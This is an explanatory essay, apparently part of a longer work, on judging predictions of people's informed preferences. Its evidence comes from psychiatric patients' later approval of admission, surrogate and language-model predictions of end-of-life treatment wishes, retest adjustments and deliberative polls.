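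The 52% overstates the support for Stone's theory, because about two in five of the patients who said no had entered hospital voluntarily. Among the involuntary patients who had said no, 61% still believed afterwards that they had not needed to be there.

Two later projects focused on involuntary patients and asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Researchers counted anything above 5 as approval. In England, they recruited patients at 22 hospitals between 2003 and 2005. They reached 396 of them a year after admission, and 40% of those approved. At sites in eleven European countries, 55% of patients approved one month after admission and 63% after three months. About one in nine of those who answered at three months chose the neutral midpoint, which the researchers grouped with disapproval.

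The English result is lower and comes later, but the two projects interviewed different samples, so the difference doesn't show that approval fades. After three months, 86% of patients at the Italian site, in Naples, approved, compared with 46% at the Swedish one. Differences between sites persisted after the researchers allowed for sex, diagnosis and living situation. Doctors in Naples may have been better at judging whom to commit, but they may also have treated their patients better, or their patients may have been more reluctant to criticise a hospital.

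In the English study, patients' odds of approving a year later were 27% higher for each extra point of satisfaction with their treatment in the first week, on a scale from 0 to 10. If kinder treatment causes some of this difference, a hospital with kinder staff will get a higher approval rate than another hospital that is equally good at choosing whom to commit.

### Patients who did not answer

All three projects lost many patients between the first interview and the last. The table shows how far the approval rate could move if all the lost patients had approved or all had disapproved. The American row covers only patients who first said they didn't need hospital. There were about 104 of them, since 76% of the 433 said they did need it.

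| Study | First interview | Follow-up answers | Approval among those who answered | If all the missing disapproved | If all the missing approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two US hospitals, weeks after discharge | about 104 | 64 | 52% | 32% | 70% |
| England, one year | 778 | 396 | 40% | 20% | 69% |
| Eleven European countries, three months | 2,326 | 1,497 | 63% | 41% | 76% |

With that much missing data, we can't tell from any of the three studies whether most patients approved. The ranges widen further if we include eligible patients who never gave a first interview, who made up about half of the total in both European projects. Approval in England could then be anywhere from 10% to 85%.

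The extremes are unlikely. Gardner and colleagues found that the patients lost to follow-up had been about as likely as the others to say that they needed hospital. In England, the patients who answered after a year had rated their first week of treatment almost the same as the whole group interviewed at the start, 5.4 against 5.5. But patients who are still angry about being detained have a reason to avoid a researcher who wants to discuss it. The English researchers suspected that full follow-up would have lowered their figure of 40%.

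### Agreeing that it was needed and being glad of it

A patient can accept that they needed to be in hospital and still not feel thankful. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that two-thirds of the patients studied at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. An evaluator could therefore report that the doctors were right about most of these patients or about a minority, depending on which question they used.

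Gardner and colleagues also found that patients who changed their minds about needing hospital did not come to feel better about how they were admitted. After discharge, they reported about as much coercion, pressure and unfairness as they had at admission, and their feelings about the admission were about the same. The researchers conclude that "thank you" is a somewhat misleading name for the theory. They compare these patients to anyone who has come through an ordeal stronger but feels no gratitude to the person who imposed it.

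Asking patients whether they are grateful is probably the wrong way to score a prediction of their informed preference, because someone may prefer treatment to being left untreated and still resent the people who forced it on them. Asking whether they needed treatment isn't enough either, because it leaves open what they would have chosen instead. Katsakou and colleagues interviewed English patients about why their admission had been right or wrong. Patients with mixed views believed that they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that help at home or a shorter voluntary stay might have worked. A doctor who predicted that these patients would agree they needed treatment was right, but may have been wrong to predict that they would choose compulsory admission over help at home.

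Some patients also approve later without having changed their minds. In *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a national study in Norway, nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. If the same share of patients in the eleven-country project wanted to be in hospital from the start, and still approved three months later, they would account for almost half of the 63%. To test whether doctors can foresee a change of mind, researchers have to ask patients at admission as well, and look separately at those who objected.

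### How treatment could produce its own approval

A patient who still depends on the hospital has a reason to tell interviewers what the staff would like to hear. In the eleven-country project, half of the patients were still in hospital after one month, and they might have worried that insisting their admission was a mistake would make them appear to lack insight. Gardner and colleagues waited until patients had gone home, told them that the interviewer was a researcher and not clinical staff, and promised confidentiality.

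Treatment can also improve a patient's mood, and a cheerful person may give more favourable answers about everything. Gardner and colleagues tested whether this explained patients' new answers about needing hospital. If it did, patients should also have remembered their admission as fairer and less coercive. They didn't, and the small differences were in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that better mood doesn't explain the new answers, and it also makes it less likely that patients were trying to please the interviewer.

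The test can't rule out a change in what the patient values. A musician might compose day and night during a manic episode and fight every attempt to admit her. Three months later she takes medication, sleeps well and no longer cares about the music, so she agrees that admitting her was right. She may have recovered her old priorities, or treatment and time may have changed them, as conspiracy theories changed Bob's in Carroll and colleagues' example. In either case she could still resent the police officer who brought her in, so we can't tell the two apart by checking that her memory of coercion is stable. Knowing what she valued before the episode would help.

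Patients treated with more force don't seem more likely to approve afterwards. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, found that 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6% of the others. Patients who resist treatment most may be both more likely to receive forced medication and slower to forgive it, so the gap doesn't show the medication's effect. Still, if compulsion generally caused patients to approve of it, we might expect approval to be higher among those who were forcibly medicated.

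People can also defend a choice they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. In their later experiments, people who had accepted a swapped face became more likely to pick it when they chose again, so falsely reporting a preference can lead someone to form it.

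Memory can also be biased in favour of past choices. Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson reported in 2000 that people who had chosen between two options tended to attribute more of the good features to the one they chose and more of the bad features to the one they rejected.

These experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence that someone held a preference earlier. A patient who hears from doctors and relatives for weeks that she needed help could come to give convincing reasons for it. But the experiments used a minor decision, choosing a face, and compulsory patients know that somebody else made the choice. A bias towards one's own choices should therefore be stronger in patients who entered voluntarily. Gardner and colleagues found that voluntary patients who had first said no were more likely than compulsory patients to change their minds, although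 their doubts may have been milder to begin with.

### Why expecting to be glad may not be a reason

Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that even if a patient's later approval is sincere, well informed and reasonable, it may not show that the earlier decision was right.

One of Harman's cases is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking about conceiving a child. The girl knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks this gladness would be entirely reasonable, even if the girl later recognises that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. But the girl should still wait, because she doesn't yet have the love that would make her later preference reasonable.

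Harman argues against a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and don't expect to be a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle looks plausible for beliefs, because the truth stays the same and you can treat your better-informed future self as an expert on it. But your preferences also depend on whom you love and who you have become, and both change.

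One reply is that the girl would be glad either way. If she waits and has a son in her twenties, she will be glad of that instead, so the two predictions cancel out. Harman agrees that this exposes a problem, but thinks it misses part of what is wrong. If being glad made a choice reasonable, both choices would be reasonable, and conceiving at fourteen is not. Comparing how glad the person would be doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She would be mildly glad if she had been prudent, but passionately glad if she had a child she loved.

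The philosopher Caspar Hare suggested a simpler explanation of the mistake, that nobody can justify an action by a fact that will be true only if they take it. Harman replies that the same kind of bad reasoning may also be possible when the person would have the later preference whatever they did. She leaves open whether such cases exist, so Hare's rule still gives evaluators a reason to be wary of approval that exists only because of the treatment.

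Philip Pettit objected that Harman's cases show the principle failing only where love is involved. Harman replies that once the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe a narrower one. That seems hasty, because a future self who has simply learned more is still like an expert. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, likewise holds that our future reasons sometimes carry authority in present deliberation. Harman's own conclusion is compatible with this, since she treats expected gladness as good evidence for a choice unless something defeats it, such as misleading evidence, love for a particular person, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

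Harman's most striking cases involve coming to love someone new, which rarely happens during a few weeks in hospital, so they are a poor match for psychiatric commitment. A more realistic worry is that a patient's gratitude rests on misleading evidence, such as staff telling him falsely that he would have died without treatment. Treatment that reshapes a patient's character over several years is closer to Harman's cases, because he may no longer be able to identify with the person he was when he refused it.

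### The case for trusting the later answer

Hindsight endorsement has an advantage here that it lacks after most operations, because the earlier refusal may have rested on a mistake. A man who refuses hospital because he believes the nurses are poisoners isn't expressing an informed preference. Once he recovers, he can judge the same decision without that belief, and he knows both the illness and the treatment from experience. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, reports that some patients describe compulsory treatment as the only possible solution because they could not recognise their own need for help, while others describe it as a violation of their autonomy.

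The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, argues that later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but may show that doctors were right "not to place excessive value" on it. The American figures give this some support, because 33 patients came to think they had needed hospital and 9 came to think they had not. If patients had changed their minds at random, about as many should have switched in each direction.

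It is less clear whether recovery from illness explains the switches. Patients who said at admission that they didn't need hospital had milder symptoms on average than those who said they did, so some of them may have been right. Those who later changed their minds had been no more ill at admission than those who didn't. In England, however, patients who were functioning worse at admission were more likely to approve a year later, as we would expect if serious illness had clouded their judgment. Symptom scores don't measure the ability to judge one's own need for treatment. A direct test would compare patients who regained that ability with those who didn't.

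A later "no" is also hard to interpret. Of the 23 American patients who denied at admission both that they needed to be in hospital and that they had a mental illness, only 8 later thought they had needed it. The other 15 may have been right, or may still have been too ill to judge. If an evaluator counts every "yes" as recovered judgment and every "no" as lingering illness, no answer can show that the doctor was wrong. To avoid this, someone has to assess each patient's ability to judge without knowing what the patient said about the admission.

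Recovered patients may also remember too little of their illness to judge the decision well. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. They asked each patient how he or she would react to a person in the condition described in the patient's own medical chart. Nine people are too few to estimate an approval rate, but larger studies could use the same question. It gives patients facts they may have forgotten and draws their attention to how the decision looked at the time.

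### Deciding in advance

Patients can also answer before treatment, while they are well. In a self-binding directive, a person with a recurring illness describes the signs of a coming episode and states what others should do when those signs appear, even if the person objects. The musician might write that if she sleeps two hours a night for a week and starts giving away her savings, her doctor should admit her to hospital whatever she says. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

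Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK who said they had bipolar disorder. Self-binding directives were endorsed by 82%, most of whom explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. About 12% rejected the directives, citing practical problems, human rights or the validity of their thinking during an episode. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey and were judging a proposal, so the figures don't show how people feel after a doctor has enforced a directive against them.

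If a patient approves of an admission in a directive written beforehand, the admission can't have caused her approval. The musician writes her directive before she has been treated for that episode, so her answer can't come from gratitude for the treatment, dependence on the ward or tastes that the treatment gave her. Outcome bias can't affect her answer either, since nobody knows yet how the admission will go. Researchers could use directives to score doctors' predictions. They would keep the directives sealed, ask a doctor who hadn't read them what each patient would want in a future crisis, and compare the doctor's answers with the directives.

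Earlier admissions can still influence what she writes. People usually have to go through an episode to learn its warning signs, so her directive may reflect any changes the last hospital stay made to her values and memories. She must also predict how a future crisis will feel, and may have forgotten how frightening the ward was or how much the music meant to her. Her circumstances can also change after she signs, for example if a home-treatment team opens nearby.

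Following the directive also assumes that the musician's wishes when well should override their wishes when ill. Most people in Gergel's survey accepted this for themselves, which is a better basis for overruling them than a doctor's guess. But some of those who disagreed believed that their judgment during an episode was as much their own as at any other time, and a directive written while they are well can't show whether they are right.

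## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves

Most people never write an advance directive of any kind. If one of them falls into a coma, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. Nobody can check the surrogate's prediction at the time. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking it later is also hard. A patient who goes untreated may die, and one who recovers may give a different answer from the one they would have given before the illness.

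Researchers therefore test surrogates on people who can still answer for themselves. They ask each person which treatments he or she would want in imaginary medical situations. A relative, a doctor or an algorithm predicts the answers without seeing them, and the researchers count the matches. In a typical question, quoted in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), a stroke has left you in a coma, and you can't breathe without a machine. After a few months, the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake up. Would you have wanted the doctors to try to revive you if your heart stopped?

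As with a self-binding directive, hindsight can't bias these answers because people give them before any treatment. But they are describing what they would want in a situation they have usually never been in and may know very little about.

### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by the same three researchers, pooled 16 studies of this kind. The studies covered 151 scenarios, most of them about life-saving treatment, and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted 68% of the patients' answers correctly. Surrogates picked by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

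Some evidence suggests that the right kind of conversation helps surrogates predict what a patient would want. The review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists a 1994 study that linked prior discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study, surrogates predicted more accurately if they had first listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. A casual remark about never wanting to live on machines probably reveals little about whether someone would want antibiotics for pneumonia.

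Accuracy also depends on the situation. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the surrogates in the 2006 review correctly predicted 79% of patients' answers about their current health but only 58% of their answers about dementia.

A very high score can mean little if nearly everyone gives the same answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* describes an experiment with 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients imagined having a stroke and decided whether they would want tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and the surrogates predicted their decisions.

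| | Patient would want the drug | Patient would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted "yes" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted "no" | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right 96% of the time. Always predicting "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time, because 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would refuse it.

Researchers allow for this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.18 in this scenario and −0.02 in another of the experiment's four. On average across all four, the surrogates matched 76.5% of the patients' answers, which would look like a good result without the kappas.

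### Predicting from similar patients

If a stranger can predict a patient's wishes so well, doctors may not need to ask a relative. In a 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance that they would be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. They based the rule on surveys of Americans, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

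The rule, a single sentence about what most Americans want, predicted 78.5% of answers correctly. Surrogates, relatives who had known the patient for decades, did no better in the same scenarios, at 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the researchers could only apply the rule to relatively easy scenarios involving familiar things such as comas. Many scenarios also gave no numerical chance of recovery, so the researchers had to treat gloomy wording as a "no" and hopeful wording as a "yes".

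In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and record their age, gender, education, religion and other characteristics, along with their health, values and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then predict what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. For example, it might estimate that 90% of highly educated older men would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

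*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that hospitals are likely to have on record, and a third used more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did. The best model was 70.6% accurate, averaged over five rounds of testing on people left out of the training data.

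Comparing the models with partners is more informative than comparing them with the 68% in the older review, because partners and models were predicting the same answers. But 70.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people wanted CPR. If 65% did, a model that always predicted "yes" would be 65% accurate, about six points lower.

Critics of the patient preference predictor object that group statistics ignore the patient's own reasons. A prediction should be scored on whether it is correct, whatever its basis, but relying on group statistics affects which patients receive the wrong treatment. If 90% of men like a certain patient would refuse antibiotics, a predictor based on group data will be wrong every time about the 10% who would accept them. Relatives may make more mistakes overall, but they have some chance of knowing that a particular man is unusual.

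### A language model for one person

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes to meet this objection by fine-tuning a language model, or training it further, on text written by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Doctors could then question this "digital psychological twin" about treatment.

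Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor based on similar patients might show that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it to continue. The researchers also want the model to predict how involved she would want her family to be in the decision and how certain she would be about her preferences.

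They argue that the model wouldn't have to be very good to be useful, because surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". Surrogates averaged 68% on mostly yes-or-no questions, so this is too harsh as an overall summary, but it is close to the truth for dementia and some of the stroke scenarios.

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. Other researchers have tested the simpler approach of putting some of a person's answers into a language model's prompt and asking it to predict the rest. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, cost,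 and limits on health. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4's accuracy was 53% with five sample answers, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten, after which it levelled off. GPT-4 was more accurate when the two treatments were clearly different, as relatives presumably would be.

The 70.5% figure may be weak evidence of how well a model predicts individuals' wishes. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a conference poster, says earlier results of about 70% came from homogeneous preference data, and treats it as an open question whether GPT-4 can predict choices when patients' preferences differ. If all patients weigh survival against cost similarly, a model can do well by learning the average trade-off.

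*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that prompting is enough. In the study, people chose which patient should receive a donated kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's answers led to little or no systematic improvement in their predictions of that person's other answers. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers predicted 82.4% correctly, or 76.1% in a version that allowed for indecision. The 20 answers therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. These were moral judgments about strangers, so a model might be better or worse at predicting decisions about a person's own treatment.

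The test closest to the real task is also the smallest. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train a GPT-4o agent to make decisions about CPR for them. Participants entered what mattered to them, such as independence or avoiding suffering, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks left to live. In each one, they made their own choice, saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning, and reported whether they agreed. The agent used their latest answers and feedback in the next scenario.

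After reading the agent's argument, participants agreed with its recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). The recommendation matched the choice they had made beforehand in only 56 cases (74.7%). In the other nine cases of agreement, the agent had not predicted their original choice, but they then switched to the opposite one. The agent may have pointed out something they had overlooked, in which case their new answer is closer to their informed preference, or it may simply have persuaded them.

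Even the 56 matches are not much evidence that the agent understood individuals. Most participants wanted CPR in the first two scenarios and refused it in the last three. Predicting this pattern for all 15 people would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, three fewer than the agent. The comparison slightly favours this simple rule, because the rule is based on the results, but with so few people the agent's three-match lead could easily be luck.

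A test on real patients would have different problems. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a plan to test predictions with patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. The researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. Patients who died after doctors withheld treatment can't say that they would have wanted it, and survivors answer in hindsight, like the psychiatric patients who looked back on their admission. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are about to lose capacity, so that researchers can record their wishes shortly beforehand and again if they recover.

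### People change their minds

All these scores treat the recorded answer as the truth, but many people give a different answer when asked again. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and found 10 in which at least half of the patients changed their preferences over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites an earlier review, which found that most patients' preferences are stable but about 30% change unpredictably. The reviews may differ partly because of how often researchers asked. Murali and colleagues found that instability was associated with the number of assessments, and patients who are asked more often have more opportunities to change their answers.

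The wish to live longer seems especially unstable. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers followed frail older people for 24 weeks and repeatedly asked how important various goals were. At least 80% were consistent about goals such as being comfortable and staying independent. Only 33 of 54 (61%) were consistent about extending life, the goal that matters most for decisions about CPR.

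Murali and colleagues link these changes in preference to patients' health, emotions and understanding of their prognosis. Some of the changes are noise. For example, a patient who refuses CPR after a bad night and accepts it the next morning may have no settled preference. Other changes bring patients closer to an informed preference, as when someone who wanted CPR refuses it after learning how ill they are. A predictor that matched that person's earlier answer would have been wrong about what they would want if informed.

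### What a two-minute video changed

People often answer without knowing what they are choosing. One of Sim's participants said she would accept CPR if the scenario left out the suffering involved, "because I'm assuming I return to normal". She would refuse if she knew she would spend the rest of her life in intensive care with a tube. A relative who knew her well might correctly predict her "yes" without realising that it depended on her assuming she would return to normal.

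Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009), in *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, tested how much such assumptions matter. They read a description of advanced dementia to 200 people aged 65 or over and asked what care they would want if they developed it. The options were life-prolonging care, limited care without CPR, or comfort care, which treats only symptoms. Ninety-four of the participants, chosen at random, also watched a two-minute video of a patient with the disease before answering. The video is a decision aid, like those in the trials about regret, but here the researchers measured what people chose.

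*Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* reports that the share who chose comfort care was 22 percentage points higher in the video group than in the group who only heard the description. By the reasoning used earlier for Lonnie's milk, at least 22% of the description-only group would have switched to comfort care if they had seen the video. A predictor that matched every answer this group gave would score 100%, but it would be wrong about what at least 22% of them, and possibly many more, would have chosen after the video.

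Another study by Volandes's team asked the same people for their preferences before and after the video. The share who preferred comfort care rose from 50% to 89.2%, so at least 39% changed their answer. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked twice, but the randomised trial suggests this is unlikely to explain most of the change.

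The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In 2011 the team repeated the experiment at a rural clinic with 76 people. The video group again preferred comfort care more often, but *Death in the Digital Age*, a review, describes the difference as slight. Only 33 people saw the video, too few to measure the difference precisely.

Patients facing a real decision about CPR also responded to a video. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* includes a trial with 246 people in hospital with advanced heart failure. Among those who received a video and a checklist, 68% would forgo CPR, compared with 35% of those who heard only a verbal description. The video group also scored higher on a knowledge test (4.1 against 3.0), which suggests that the video informed patients as well as affecting them emotionally. Many of these patients would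 have answered differently with better information, even though they already had the illness.

The video doesn't settle what an informed patient would want. Two minutes of film show how a patient with dementia looks to a visitor, but not whether the patient is content. The choice of footage can matter too. *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video* (Volhard, Jessen and colleagues, 2018) compared films of the same woman that stressed either her deficits or her remaining abilities. Still, someone who has only heard the disease described learns more about it by seeing it, and most predictors are scored against people who have not seen it.

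### The retest ceiling

Researchers often adjust for the retest ceiling, the limit that people's own inconsistency sets on accuracy, by dividing the predictor's score by the share of answers that people repeat when asked again:

adjusted score = share of answers predicted correctly ÷ share of answers people repeat

If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, and a predictor matches 68% of their answers, the adjusted score is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85.

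Park and colleagues (2024) used this adjustment when they had language models simulate over 1,000 people, based on transcripts of two-hour interviews. They reported a score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. As *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains, this score is the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently the participants repeated their own answers. Earp and colleagues cite it as an accuracy of about 85%, which sounds as if the models got 85% of the answers right. If the participants repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean the models got 68% right.

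Larger tests have been less encouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected answers to over 500 questions from more than 2,000 people, and repeated some of the questions so that others could compare the accuracy of simulations with people's own consistency. In a large set of studies, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* found that simulations built from detailed personal information were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without it. The simulated and real answers had an average correlation of 0.20. At that level, one set of answers accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other.

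A model that gives everyone the most common answer will often be right, but its answers don't distinguish one person from another. This is why accuracy can be high while the correlation is low, and why the surrogates in the stroke study scored 96%. The adjustment makes the problem harder to notice because it also raises the score for guessing. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right half the time, so with an 80% retest rate its adjusted score is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63. A score of 0.85 is only about 0.22 above that.

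The adjustment also assumes that 80% is the best any predictor could do. As the opening section showed, a predictor that was right about everyone's usual answer could match up to 89% of new answers, giving it an adjusted score above 1. This affects what 0.85 means:

- If everyone wavers equally, giving their usual answer 89% of the time, a predictor that matches 68% of answers is right about the usual answers of 73% of people.
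- If 60% of people never waver and the other 40% answer at random, the same predictor is right about 80% of those who have a settled answer.

In both cases, the predictor is right about fewer people than the adjusted score of 0.85 suggests.

The retest rate can be misleading if changes in people's answers are not random. Some patients may have learned more about their illness between the two interviews. Dividing by the retest rate treats their new answers as noise and does not penalize the predictor for missing them. Other people may remember their first answer and repeat it to appear consistent, which raises the retest rate and makes the adjusted score too low. A suitable retest would ask the same people the same questions after enough time for them to forget their answers, but before their health or knowledge changes much.

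A retest can't reveal an error that people make every time. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they want CPR, but 30 of them do so only because they firmly believe it nearly always restores people to normal. Suppose also that everyone gives the same answer when asked again, so the retest rate is 100%. Predictor A correctly predicts what everyone says, so it scores 100% against their stated answers. Predictor B correctly predicts what everyone would say if informed, so it scores only 70% because those 30 people would change their answers. Against informed preferences, A scores 70% and B scores 100%. If the answers also varied at random, the evaluator would divide both predictors' scores by the same retest rate, which can't change their order.

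Predictions by relatives and language models can easily reflect the patient's mistake. A daughter who, like her mother, thinks that CPR usually works will predict her mother's "yes" more reliably than a nurse who has seen it fail, and a model fitted to the mother's emails will pick up her misconceptions too. Agreement between the patient, the daughter and the model would then look like strong evidence that the mother wants CPR, even though she would refuse it if it were accurately described to her.

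Evaluators could avoid rewarding this by informing people before recording their answers. A survey for a patient preference predictor could start with the dementia video. Showing it first might also reduce the noise. When Volandes and colleagues interviewed 84 people again six weeks after showing them the video, only five had changed their preference, a significantly smaller share than in the group that hadn't seen it. A predictor built from informed answers could score worse on the usual test than one built from uninformed answers, even if it better predicted what patients would want if they knew what the disease was like.

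## Deliberative polls, which inform a sample and ask again

Showing people a two-minute video before asking for their preferences can correct one mistaken assumption, but questions of public policy usually depend on many facts that most voters have little reason to learn. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public, inform them over a few days and survey them again. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think "if it thought more earnestly and had more information", which is almost the definition of an informed preference.

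### The first poll

Luskin and colleagues designed the first deliberative poll, which took place in Manchester in April 1994 and dealt with crime. Interviewers questioned 869 randomly selected British voters at home, then invited them to a weekend in Manchester with expenses paid and a £50 fee, and 301 came. The organisers sent participants a booklet setting out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. At the event, participants spent five and a half hours in small groups led by trained moderators, three hours questioning experts, and two hours questioning members of parliament from the three main parties. They then answered the same 49 policy questions as before, such as whether courts should send more convicts to prison.

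Deliberative polls test two theories about why voters' ignorance might not matter. One is that people use shortcuts, such as following a party they trust, to reach the opinions they would hold if informed. The other is that individuals' mistakes cancel out, so the public has the same average opinion as an informed public would. If either theory is right, informing a sample shouldn't change its average opinion. Other researchers estimate the effect of information by statistically comparing well-informed and poorly informed voters in ordinary surveys, but a deliberative poll informs people and compares their opinions before and after.

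Deliberative polls are the nearest thing to observing informed preferences on a large scale. Participants answer for themselves, so nobody has to infer their preferences from experts' choices. They answer before any policy takes effect, so outcome bias can't distort their judgment. An evaluator can read the briefing in advance, seal a prediction and compare it with the results of the second survey.

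However, the change in opinion between the two surveys combines the effects of the briefing, other information, discussion and being watched. Participants in Manchester knew that they would meet politicians and might appear on television. Luskin and colleagues report that many participants in such events start following the news and discussing the subject at home well before they arrive. At the event, each small group has a different conversation, so two people with the same booklet may hear different facts.

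### Three days in Brussels

The Europolis poll of 2009 provides better evidence because it had a control group. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compares 348 people from across the European Union who attended a three-day event with 729 who did not. The participants discussed immigration and climate change in 25 small groups, with interpreters, and questioned experts and politicians. They answered questions in April, on arrival in May, at the end of the event and in August. The control group answered in April and August.

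The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 10. Higher scores mean a more favourable attitude to immigrants, more support for fighting climate change at the expense of growth, a greater sense that the issue is serious, or a stronger sense of being European.

| | Participants: April | On arrival | At the end | August | Control group: April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
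| Climate before growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 | 5.80 |
| Immigration is serious | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 | 5.61 |
| Climate change is serious | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 | 7.62 |
| Feels European | 7.11 | – | – | 7.53 | 6.76 | 6.83 |

Participants became 0.32 points more favourable to immigrants between April and August, while the control group barely changed. On climate policy they moved by 0.45 points, but the control group also moved by 0.24. Sanders estimates that taking part raised both scores by nearly 0.4 points, after allowing for people's starting opinions, education, politics and other characteristics. Participants also became more satisfied with EU democracy and more positive about their country's membership, but no more willing to let the EU decide policy.

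These changes are modest on an 11-point scale. They are large enough to count against the theory that individual mistakes cancel out, but a prediction of no change would have been off by only about a third of a point on immigration. A system that claims to predict informed opinion therefore has to be more accurate than simply predicting no change.

### Why opinions changed

If participants changed their minds because they learned relevant facts, their final answers are good evidence of informed preferences. Sanders tested this explanation and four others, and found that none explained the changes well.

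The people who came were more educated and more interested in politics than the control group, and more of them were women. Sanders reweighted their answers to correct for this, and the effects hardly changed. But he couldn't rule out that people who accept such an invitation are easier to persuade. Interviewing everyone the organisers had invited, including the 252 who didn't come, would have provided a fairer comparison with the control group.

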